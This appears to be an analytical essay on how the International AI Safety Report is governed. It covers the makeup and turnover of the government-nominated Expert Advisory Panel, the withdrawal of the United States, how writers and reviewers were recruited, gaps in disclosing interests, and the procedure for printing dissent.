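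The rules also call for a re-evaluation of the membership after each "AI Safety Summit", without specifying who should carry it out. Three more summits have taken place since Bletchley Park, and the UK does not appear to have published the result of any re-evaluation. No country from outside the original 30 has joined. The summits have grown a great deal. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the declaration at New Delhi in February 2026. A small Panel is more practical, because a meeting of 90 people is not much use for discussing a draft, but that does not explain why its members should be the countries that the UK happened to invite to a two-day conference in 2023.

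### What members can and cannot do

Members advise the Chair on the report's content, mostly by commenting on drafts. Under the rules, the Panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. Members can also influence an edition's scope before it is written. In the foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked them for "initially shaping the report's scope". *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from the sustainable development institute IISD, also lists shaping the scope among the Panel's tasks in 2026.

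The July 2025 membership list adds a duty that is not in the 2024 rules. According to the UK government, the Panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is an odd requirement because members don't control the findings, and might have to promote a passage they had objected to. In practice the duty seems to be light. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page for the latest edition, names Australia's Panel member and the Australian organisations that contributed, and summarises some of the findings.

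Panel members do not vote and cannot approve or block the text. Since October 2025, the report's publications have also described the Panel's role more narrowly. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) states that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The contributor list in the January 2025 edition had no such sentence. The new wording protects a nominee whose government dislikes AI regulation, which may be why the editors added it, though they gave no reason.

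The Panel may have had more say over the report's rules than over its text. The UK government's web page for the 2025 edition describes the principles and procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel" (UK government, 2025). If so, the members accepted the limits on their own role. The UK published the rules on the day it unveiled the Panel, so it is unclear whether the members agreed to them privately beforehand or approved them later. In either case, the Panel could reasonably expect a say before anyone changed the rules.

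### How the numbers changed

The Panel began with 32 seats. The 2024 rules describe 31 seats for nominees from nations and one for a nominee from the UN, whereas the UK government counted 30 nations, the EU and the UN in its press release of the same day. The two descriptions match if the rules count the EU as one of the 31 "nations".

New Zealand brought the number of countries to 30. The interim edition of May 2024 lists its nominee, Gill Jolly, as a Panel member, and the total announced that February is correct only if New Zealand already had its seat. It therefore advised on the report for at least five months before joining the Bletchley Declaration in October.

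The OECD joined next, bringing the Panel to 33 seats. The interim edition does not list it, but the January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, lists Jerry Sheehan, the head of the OECD's science directorate. The OECD therefore joined after the Seoul summit or very shortly before it, around the time the rules called for a re-evaluation. The UK has not explained the addition and did not amend the rules to include it. The OECD later helped produce scenarios for the 2026 edition, so its nominee had a small, public conflict of interest in reviewing a draft that contained the organisation's own work.

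In 2026 the Panel was back to 32 members, representing 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, abstract; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States was no longer represented.

A reader of the edition could easily miss this. The main text refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true of a Panel with 32 seats, but many people will take it to mean more than 30 countries. The list of contributors leaves out the US without comment.

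Published totals can also mislead because they count seats rather than people. In July 2025, the UK described the Panel as having representatives from 30 nations, but two of those nations, Australia and the Philippines, were still "awaiting nomination". Australia later nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. By February 2026, the edition's author list included 32 Panel members, one for every remaining seat.

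### Who the members work for

The July 2025 list gives each member's job, so the 31 people then on the Panel can be sorted by employer. The table corrects one apparent mistake in the entry for South Korea.

| Employer | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| National ministry, government office or public agency | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, the UAE, the UK, the US |
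| University or research institute | 7 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
| International body | 3 | The EU, the OECD, the UN |
| Company | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Hard to classify (a policy council, an expert committee, a technology centre, an innovation body) | 4 | Indonesia, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |
| Nobody yet | 2 | Australia, the Philippines |

At least 18 of the 31 members were officials, a majority even if all four doubtful cases are counted under research.

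The UK government's official list gives the wrong job title for South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee. It calls him "Technical Adviser to the Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is also the title of the Nigerian nominee, Olubunmi Ajala, three rows above. Both the interim edition and the January 2025 edition place Lee in the engineering department at Seoul National University, and the Korean minister who wrote a foreword to the interim edition led a ministry with a different name. Somebody almost certainly copied the Nigerian title into the wrong row. The error is harmless, but the list describes a professor as a government adviser, and the UK government records no update to it after 4 July 2025.

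A panel member's employer is only a rough guide to their expertise. The officials include three chief science advisers, from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, whose job is to explain research to ministers, and a Turkish director general for EU and foreign relations, whose title suggests diplomacy more than computer science. The interim edition lists Andrea Monti, Italy's nominee, at the University of Chieti-Pescara. Eight months later he was a legal expert for an Italian government undersecretary, though he may well have held both jobs at once.

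The rules do not say in what capacity a Panel nominee serves, so outsiders cannot tell whether most members comment on drafts for themselves or for their governments. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, is a researcher, but he is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. Companies also review drafts separately, but Kitano comments as Japan's nominee. The US nominee, Abby Warren, was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, responsible for AI and technology. A lawyer can spot a sentence that sounds like a legal standard, but is less likely to notice that a benchmark has been misread.

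The academic members have changed the least. All seven people in the university row were on the Panel for the interim edition in May 2024 and remained in February 2026. Of the 15 seats that national officials held in July 2025, six changed occupants at least once over the same period, if the American departure counts as a change. The numbers are small, and Australia, which is in neither group because its seat was vacant, replaced one researcher with another. Still, higher turnover among officials makes sense, since a new government or posting can end their involvement. Each replacement has to learn what the Panel previously discussed.

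### Nomination or scientific standing

The UK could have chosen the Panel's members for their scientific reputation and asked governments to accept the result. Newer bodies have moved closer to that approach. According to the United Nations, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began with an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Assessors judged the applicants on merit, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. Governments still made the final decision, through the General Assembly, which appointed all 40 in February 2026.

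Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity for a renewable term of 24 months, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Most work in academia, and each has signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment. The rules for Bengio's Panel do not require similar declarations, even though its members see unpublished drafts.

The best argument for letting governments nominate Panel members is that their nominees can get access to ministers. A chief science adviser who has spent months commenting on a draft can explain it to a minister quickly, and is more likely to get a meeting than a foreign professor. A government also has more reason to read a report that one of its own people worked on. Nomination probably made it easier to include China as well, because the Chinese government could pick someone it trusted. In 2024 the UK had some grounds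 for hoping that the Panel would, in the words of its press release, "build a broad consensus" on the research.

The drawback is that people without the relevant expertise may judge scientific claims, and those with the expertise may object to a paragraph for non-scientific reasons. An official from a country with a large AI industry may call a passage on risk exaggerated because the evidence is weak or because the passage is inconvenient, and the comment could be worded the same way in either case. The writers have to answer it on its merits, but they also know which government it came from.

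Two features of the process keep this drawback fairly small. The report has a separate group of senior advisers, whom the Chair appoints for their research, so it does not depend on the Panel for scientific advice. The Panel also only advises and cannot change the text, which makes nomination by governments much less risky.

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission from Oxford on the design of the UN's panel, proposed an advisory council of government representatives "to encourage political buy-in". The council could amend the wording of reports, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment, and would approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. If Bengio's Panel of 32 worked like this, approval without consensus would take 22 votes, so any 11 members could block an edition. That is a serious drawback when summits set the deadlines.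 But governments would find it harder to disown a report they had voted for, and the events of early 2026 showed how easily a government can disown this one.

### The departure of the United States

The US had a seat from the start. Its nominee for the interim edition and the January 2025 edition was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Donald Trump returned to office that month, and by July Warren had replaced Khan. The new administration therefore seems to have kept the seat and filled it with its own choice, although it was already sceptical of international work on AI safety. The US had declined to join the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

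The US seat probably became vacant in late 2025 or early 2026. The US was on the list of members in July 2025 but not when the new edition came out on 3 February 2026. In November, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described the Panel as having representatives from 30 countries. This is only weak evidence that the US seat was still filled, because the UK had used the same figure in July, when two seats were vacant.

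Bengio confirmed on the day of publication that the US had not supported the edition. In an interviewer's paraphrase, he said the US had provided feedback on earlier versions but "declined to sign the final version". The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment. Bengio did not treat US support as essential, though he said that the more consensus there was around the world, the better.

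It is unclear what the US declined to sign, since the 2024 rules do not provide for signatures and the Panel's members are not supposed to approve the text. The Secretariat may have privately asked each government to confirm that it wanted to be named, and the US said no. Or the US may have withdrawn its nominee, which is enough under the rules to end a country's participation. Bengio or the interviewer may also have used "sign" loosely to mean something less formal.

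The list of authors is probably the closest thing to a signature. The 2026 edition's formal citation has 92 names, including the 32 members of the Panel but not Warren. A nominee who stays on the Panel to the end is named as an author despite having had no vote on the report, and a government that rejects the report's emphasis might well not want one of its lawyers on that list. The rules would have let the US disagree more mildly by having a differing view printed, but that would have put it on record as objecting to particular claims. By leaving, it avoided having to say which claims, if any, it thought were wrong.

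The US may have disliked the edition's content, or it may have been leaving international arrangements in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. A speech at the New Delhi summit a few weeks later fits both explanations. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), head of the US delegation and director of the White House science office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and warned other countries against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. He also complained that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" helps established companies and shuts out developing countries. He criticised a UN forum by name but did not mention the report.

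A general retreat cannot fully explain the decision, however, because the US signed the New Delhi declaration that same month, which Brookings called noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. One difference is that governments negotiate the wording of a summit declaration before they sign it, whereas the US could only suggest changes to the report, which Bengio could reject. This may have had nothing to do with the decision, but it is the weakness of a Panel without a vote, because a member unhappy with the final text has little leverage except to withhold its name.

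Since then, the US has been cool towards international governance but has not boycotted it. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the US sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe this as participation "at the working level". They also report that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

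Technical cooperation has also continued. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the US among the members of an international network of government AI institutes, which met in Seoul that summer. The American institute is part of the Department of Commerce, which had supplied both US nominees to the Panel. In May 2026 the institute agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to Tanner and colleagues. So the US government is still studying much of what the report covers and comparing methods with the institute that houses the report's Secretariat. It does not appear to have explained its absence from the report or to have rejoined.

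The US departure did little damage to the research in the 2026 edition. Many of its writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed it. But nobody in the US government now has the job of promoting the findings there, which matters because the US has more influence over the leading AI companies than any other country. American officials also commented on drafts, and the writers may have changed passages as a result, but the list of contributors doesn't show the US government's involvement.

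### What government backing amounts to

The Office of the Chair described the 2026 edition as "backed by" the Panel, not by the governments that nominated its members. Press coverage has tended to shorten this to say that the countries themselves backed the report. That is a much bigger claim, and its strongest version contradicts the edition's disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it or of the individual advisers.

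Most governments have nominated someone to the panel and let that person comment on drafts. Nearly all of the countries also agreed at Bletchley Park to support the report's development. Neither step commits them to the findings or required them to pay for anything. The UK and the hosts of later summits (so far South Korea, France and India) have each also supplied a foreword from a minister. These forewords, in which ministers recommend the report under their own names, are the clearest support any government has given it.

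Even the forewords sometimes do more than endorse the report. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, praised its treatment of model testing and safety commitments. He also raised priorities that are more India's than the report's, arguing that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

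The backing has some value. Thirty governments, including China's and, for two years, America's, let their nominees be named in a document that discusses loss of control and AI-assisted biological weapons as serious risks. Governments are usually careful about such things, and the American departure suggests that at least one of them thought being named meant something. But governments can easily give or withdraw this backing. A minister who wants to know whether a particular country accepts the report's conclusions can't tell from the Panel list and should probably ask that country.

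## Choosing the writers and senior advisers

Outsiders know little about how the 33 writers of the 2026 edition got the job.

### Recruitment

The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers. The Secretariat advises him and handles recruitment. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, writers should come "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", but the rules set no minimum qualification and no quotas by country or discipline, and do not bar people with a stake in the subject. Contributors share credit for the whole report, and the organisers must publish their names.

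Mila (2024) advertised for writers on 16 February, two weeks after the UK published these rules. Its *Call for applications* was much more specific than the rules. It offered one to two weeks of full-time work in March, with co-authorship and unspecified pay. A writer would draft one or more sections of up to ten pages, ask experts for comments, revise the text after the Panel and others had read it, and check it again after the central writers had edited it. Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience. Mila also encouraged applications from under-represented groups, including citizens of countries with little voice in AI policy.

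Mila excluded anyone who worked for a commercial company, though companies comment on drafts. This kept out many of the people who know the most about unreleased models, but including them would have let developers assess their own products.

Mila advertised for specialists in misuse, systemic risks, the evaluation of frontier models, and risk management. The advertisement did not mention bias, copyright or environmental damage, yet the interim edition has a section on each, so Bengio or the Secretariat presumably invited some writers directly. Neither Mila nor the UK appears to have published how many people applied or how many of the interim edition's writers were recruited through the advertisement. The two full editions do not explain how Bengio found their writers either.

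The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, and Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, for the podcast *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). In StationLM's transcript, Clare says that Bengio selected the senior advisers himself. He does not say how Bengio picked the writers, and the interviewer did not ask.

Casper was then a final-year PhD student at MIT and had written for all three editions. Doctoral students can be good choices to write a report for ministers because they often know the newest papers better than their professors do and can more easily find the time. The senior advisers are there partly to supply the experience that younger writers lack.

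### What "100 experts" counts

Publicity for the report tends to count everyone involved together. In October 2025 the report's website described it as "written by over 100 independent experts". The edition current at the time had 96 contributors, 30 of whom drafted it. The table separates the groups, using each edition's list of contributors.

| | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
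|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, in the edition's own description | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Writers, including those in charge | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Panel members | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Advisers to the Chair | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these groups | 76 | 96 | 92 |

The interim edition's count of 75 excludes Bengio, while the January 2025 edition's count of 96 includes him. The 2026 edition has the biggest headline number but credits 92 authors, fewer than the edition before it. Adding the 14 Secretariat members would bring that total to 106, while adding the 71 informal reviewers it thanks instead would bring it to 163. Bengio and colleagues do not explain which of these people they counted.

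The executive summary describes the report as "written with guidance from over 100 independent experts". "Guidance" is fair, but "independent" is harder to defend because the figure includes the Panel, most of whose members in July 2025 were officials.

The single total of 96 has led to mistakes about who chose the authors as well as about who wrote the text. When the January 2025 edition came out, Mila described its team as "96 international experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD". Those governments and organisations had nominated 33 of them, and Bengio, who was one of the 96, had appointed the other 62. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to that edition, Dobbe (2025) made a different mistake, writing that 96 experts had written the report and that the OECD, the EU and the UN had nominated 30 of them.

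In the first two editions, the contributors jointly stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

### New leaders and a new structure

Sören Mindermann, then at Mila, was the first report's scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, was its lead writer. All 17 people who drafted the interim edition stayed on for the January 2025 edition, and 13 more joined them. The contributor list showed nearly all the other writers at the same rank.

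Mindermann and Privitera also planned the second report. Bengio and colleagues list them as advisers to the Chair from February to July 2025 and as consultants after that. In the Second Key Update of November 2025, the UK government gave each of them the title "Interim Lead 2026", which suggests they ran the project until its new leaders arrived. The new leaders were Clare, a former research manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Clare and Prunkl were already the lead writers of the First Key Update in October.

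The 2026 team had four levels: two lead writers, three chapter leads (apparently one for each chapter), four core writers, and a writing group of 24. All seven chapter leads and core writers had worked on the November update, so the lead writers could see how a small team worked together before producing a report of more than 200 pages. Having chapter leads also makes it easier to turn 33 people's sections into one consistent document, but it concentrates influence. A chapter lead presumably affects the text far more than someone who contributed a few pages, though the shared credit doesn't show this.

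Only 13 of the 30 people who drafted the January 2025 edition also drafted the next one, and just four wrote for all three: Rishi Bommasani, Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng. Those who left include Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, and Deborah Raji, known for auditing commercial systems for bias. The most likely explanation for their departure is that the 2026 edition dropped both subjects, though neither Bengio nor the Secretariat seems to have given a reason. If so, the decision to drop them also affected who could take part in later discussions about the report's scope.

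The senior advisers changed much less. Of the 24 in 2026, all but Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University had advised on the previous edition. Nine of that edition's advisers had left, including Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund.

### The range of the 2026 team

This table sorts the 33 writers of the 2026 edition by their employer's location and type. A few classifications are judgement calls, since some small research groups work mostly online.

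| Employer's base | University or research institute | Think tank or similar | Government agency | Independent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| European Union | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No clear base | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 33 |

Two-thirds of the writers work in the US or the UK, and none works for an organisation in Africa, Latin America or India. Employers are an imperfect measure of the writers' backgrounds, because a researcher at Stanford may have grown up in Lagos. Still, someone who works in Nairobi is more likely to notice harms missing from the American literature. On this measure, the 2026 writing team did little to answer Pouget and colleagues' complaint about a "limited set of stakeholders".

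A great deal of the research on frontier AI happens in America and Britain, which is a reason for Bengio to pick many of the writers from there. But a lot of it happens in China too, so by the same standard one writer out of 33, Ng of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, is very few.

The senior advisers somewhat widen the range of countries and professions. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Teresa Ludermir is in Brazil and Alvaro Soto is in Chile. The advisers also include an economist, Daron Acemoglu, and a former member of the European Parliament, Marietje Schaake. Olubayo Adekanmbi, who was at Data Science Nigeria when the interim edition came out, advised on the first two editions but not the third, so the third had no senior adviser at an African institution.

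None of the writers is listed as working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. About a quarter work for organisations that focus mainly on the risks or governance of advanced AI, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research and Forethought. They know the literature on these subjects well, but most people who join such organisations already believe that the risks are serious. A report about risk will always attract people with that view, so Bengio has to look harder for people who disagree.

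The writers and senior advisers hold differing views on AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser since the January 2025 edition, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has warned that it could wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser since the interim edition, argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, and doubts that superintelligence is a useful way to think about it. He developed that argument with Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both full editions. Tom Davidson, who also helped write the 2026 edition, studies how AI could speed up AI research until progress becomes explosive.

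The list includes people with a real range of opinion, which makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp. But the list doesn't show how much each person contributed. Hinton and Narayanan may have argued at length over the pages on loss of control, or one of them may have sent only a paragraph of comments.

### The complaint that the report is too technical

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wrote the most detailed published criticism that bears on the choice of authors, a week after the January 2025 edition came out. He works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazardous software for decades. In this field, a model is safe or unsafe only in combination with the software, operators, managers and rules around it, so an engineer who studies only the model will miss many of the ways people get hurt.

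Dobbe argued that computer scientists and software engineers dominate the development of AI, and that the field therefore treats safety as a problem for technical fixes. He thought the report had the same bias. He also objected that it covered a list of risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how it had been negotiated.

The January 2025 team knew about Dobbe's discipline. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, had been a senior adviser since the interim edition. Dobbe acknowledged that the report described the system safety approach, but complained that it never reached the executive summary. If he was right, adding another specialist might not have helped much, because the problem was how little weight the specialists' ideas got in the part that busy people read.

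Nobody on the report's team seems to have published a reply to Dobbe, but the 2026 edition moved closer to his ideas. It acknowledges him as an informal reviewer, and one of its four core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had written a paper with him in 2024 on analysing the hazards of AI systems. The 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management", with new sections on institutional challenges and on how society can become more resilient. It is unclear whether Dobbe's response caused any of this.

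At least one technical writer, Casper, now sounds a lot like him. Casper researches technical safeguards, but he said in the podcast interview that improving them eventually stops helping much because human and institutional failures become the main source of risk. Casper called this the most important thing he had come to say.

Dobbe's other objection still applies. The 2026 edition does not explain whom Bengio and his colleagues consulted before narrowing its scope, or what those people wanted.

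### Disclosing interests

The rules call for contributors to be open about their interests, but do not define what counts as an interest, name anyone to collect declarations, or set out what happens when someone has a conflict.

The editions give little beyond affiliations and a few job changes. Besides Pascale Fung's move to Meta, the interim edition notes that Paul Christiano had gone to the US AI Safety Institute, and the January 2025 edition notes that Adekanmbi had gone to EqualyzAI. The 2026 contributor list notes no job changes.

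Of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft, five also employed one of the report's writers: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. There is nothing improper about this in a small field, but an organisation is less of an outside check on a text its own employee helped to write.

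Other interests are much harder to see. Two of the 33 writers, including Clare, are listed only as "Independent", so a reader can't tell who else pays them or used to. Mindermann was listed as "Independent" in November 2025 and at Mila in February 2026. The list also leaves out past affiliations. Hinton spent a decade at Google, and Zhang was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu until 2019, but only their universities appear. Their industry experience doesn't disqualify them and may well improve their advice, but a reader who wants to judge that has to look up their careers, and would have no way to find out whether either still owns shares.

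Experts can also have a stake in the topics they know best. Casper told the podcast that people like him probably wouldn't have a job without open-weight models, because much safety research depends on being able to take a model apart. He also described the models' dangers at length, so he wasn't lobbying for them. But the 2026 edition weighs the benefits and risks of such models, and its contributor list does not show who drafted which section, so readers cannot tell whether a writer with a stake in a topic wrote about it.

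Seats on other bodies raise a similar difficulty. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that Bengio leads a project funded by a research programme whose advisory board he joined. Kahl argues that each role can have proper oversight even when there is no evidence that anyone checks how the roles fit together, but does not accuse Bengio of breaking a rule. The same could apply to the senior advisers, many of whom sit on several boards and panels. Ludermir, for instance, is now on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, and so is Bengio.

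Older scientific panels deal with this more formally. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states sets the procedures, including those on conflicts of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Bengio's report has no plenary, so he or the Secretariat would have to write such a policy and apply it to people he picked himself. Printing the writers' names beside the sections they drafted would be easier and would let readers look for conflicts themselves.

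## Reviewing drafts and settling disagreements

Reviewers read the 2026 edition in two rounds, first as separate early drafts and then as one consolidated text.

### The 2026 review

The writers sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject. Bengio and colleagues do not say who they were, but many are probably among the 71 "informal reviewers" they thank. That list includes the labour economist David Autor, three people who had written for the previous edition, and Dobbe, who had criticised it. Comments at this stage can still change what a section covers, before revision turns mostly to wording.

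The list gives no affiliations, so it doesn't show some reviewers' ties to industry. For example, James Manyika, who joined Google as a senior executive in 2022, is listed as an informal reviewer. Google DeepMind also reviewed the draft as a company.

The writers then combined their sections into one draft for the Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The senior advisers had also guided the writing, so they were not entirely outside readers. Panel members sometimes speak for others as well as themselves. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe, described his role as a conduit for his country's AI experts.

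Finally, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair went through the feedback and used it "where appropriate", which left the choice entirely to them. The UK's 2024 rules do not require them to tell reviewers why they rejected a comment.

Text that the team adds late may get little review. The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, includes a note by Bengio on OpenAI's o3 that also discusses R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that month. The edition came out on 29 January, so the Panel had at most four weeks to read the finished note, if it saw the note at all.

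### How the review grew

The interim edition of May 2024 had a much smaller review. The Panel commented on the full draft, but Bengio excluded companies "to avoid conflicts of interest" and consulted very few civil society organisations. In the acknowledgements, the Secretariat thanks five organisations, all based in the UK, including its own host, the AI Safety Institute.

Bengio acknowledged at the time that this was too narrow. Companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI, and the report cited their research on risk, so he invited them and civil society groups to send evidence for the next edition. They later reviewed the draft as well. The table shows the number of reviewers and other helpers named in each edition, excluding the Panel and the senior advisers.

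| | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society organisations | 4 | 19 | 30 |
| Individuals | 3 | 6 | 71 |

Most organisations that reviewed the January 2025 edition also reviewed the 2026 edition, including 18 of the 19 civil society groups and 11 of the 14 companies. OpenAI did not review the 2025 edition but joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft in reviewing the 2026 one.

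By a rough count, 11 of the 18 companies in 2026 develop their own large AI models. The others include Advai, which tests AI systems, the consultancy Deloitte, and Hugging Face, which hosts models made by others. "Civil society" is also a loose label, covering the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation but also NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

The wider review made up for some gaps in the writing group, which had nobody from an African organisation. The reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi and two African companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala. Australia was especially well represented, and its government names four Australian organisations that contributed.

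No Chinese company reviewed the 2026 edition, although Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, had reviewed the January 2025 one. Of the 12 language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples of general-purpose AI, five are Chinese, including one of Zhipu's, and another five come from companies that reviewed the draft. Chinese developers apparently could not correct mistakes about their models before publication, as American companies could, though it is unclear whether the Secretariat invited any of them and they declined.

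The shorter updates between editions seem to get a lighter review. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists three people who gave comments and no reviewers from companies or civil society, even though it is largely about how companies manage risk.

### What developers add and what they risk

AI developers know things about their models that nobody else does. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders can read a company's published account of such a test, but only the company knows how its staff ran the test and what the account leaves out. Developers can also catch simpler mistakes in a draft, such as a misdescribed safety policy or a result that belongs to an older model.

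Writers can make only limited use of this knowledge. If a company says a paragraph is wrong but will not publish the evidence, they must either take its word or ignore the comment. The 2024 rules call for openness about sources, so a private comment is a poor basis for a public claim. Review by developers is most useful when it leads the writers to sources that other people can read.

Companies could get the writers to tone down passages that are bad for business. The Second Key Update, for instance, charts how often attackers got past the safeguards of particular models and names the developers. A company that does badly on such a chart has an incentive to criticize the method, though its criticism may also be correct. Large companies can probably also send more comments than a small charity can, and a writer with a deadline may give way on a small point after repeated emails.

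The UK government overstated how well the report was protected from industry and government influence. Its web page for the January 2025 edition says there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". Bengio wrote in that edition's foreword that companies and civil society groups had made the report more comprehensive, which means they influenced it. The government probably meant that no company or government could insist on a change, which is a more modest claim and fits the rules.

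Letting companies comment was still the better choice. The interim edition relied on their published research, so excluding them from its review did little to remove their perspective and made factual errors more likely.

### The dispute procedure

Most comments presumably lead to an edit or to nothing. For disagreements within the Panel, the UK government laid down a procedure in 2024.

1. The Panel meets at least twice while a report is in preparation. The Chair presides, and members give feedback on drafts.
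2. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus on the content.
3. If they can't, the Chair decides.
4. The Panel receives a near-final version of the report.
5. Members who still disagree are entitled to an offer to have their differing views noted, in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules do not define consensus, so the Chair must judge when members have reached it and when to stop trying. They also do not specify how long members have to read the near-final version, how long a note can be, who writes it, or whether the Chair may print a reply. Any of these gaps could matter a lot in the last week before a summit. For example, a member who received 200 pages on a Thursday and had to respond by Monday would find it hard to use the right to dissent.

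Only Panel members have this right, not the writers, senior advisers, companies or civil society groups. A ministry official with no background in AI is entitled to have an objection printed, but Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, is not. If Hinton thought a passage was badly wrong and could not persuade Bengio, his main options would be to accept it, complain in public or take his name off the report.

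This arrangement makes some sense, because a government's nominee needs a way to stay on the Panel without seeming to accept every line, and a printed note harms the report much less than a walkout would. But readers can't learn much from the notes about scientific disagreement among the people who made the report.

The rules deal with scientific disagreement separately. They require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree. A dispute about evidence therefore belongs in the main text, with citations, even if no one on the Panel has raised it.

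### Differing views in print

The interim edition's "Differing views" page contains two notes, both from Seoighe, who then worked at Science Foundation Ireland. It has none from the other 31 members.

In one note, Seoighe objected that the report's tone was too negative, though he did not dispute any particular finding. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could still leave readers feeling that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He worried that policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

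In his other note, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI was affecting education, democracy and the way people get information, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing the risks. He also wanted them to discuss assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights before anyone builds or deploys them, and called the lack of such discussion "a significant omission".

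Bengio printed no reply to either note. The notes appear after the conclusion, so a minister who read only the executive summary would not have known that anyone had objected. The summary does say that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable", but Seoighe had already taken that point into account.

The next edition was a little more positive about AI. According to its opening pages, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective in most applications and most of the time. This change may have been a response to Seoighe, though neither he nor Bengio seems to have said so.

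Seoighe had less success when he asked for more on human rights. The January 2025 edition has a new section on societal challenges for policymakers but none devoted to rights. In 2026, two years after his request, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their focus to emerging risks and named human rights among the broader concerns that other assessments consider, which made the subject less central to the report than before.

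Neither of the two full editions lists a section on differing views in its table of contents. The rules also allow dissent in footnotes, so this does not quite prove that nobody dissented in print, but readers no longer have an obvious place to look for it.

It also does not show that the Panel agreed. The contributors to the January 2025 edition said they still disagreed on major questions, and the 2026 edition acknowledges that they "differ on some points". The writers may have dealt with the objections by then, since they had more time than in 2024 and a larger review. Members may also have turned down the offer, because an official usually needs permission to dissent publicly and may not think a paragraph is worth the trouble.

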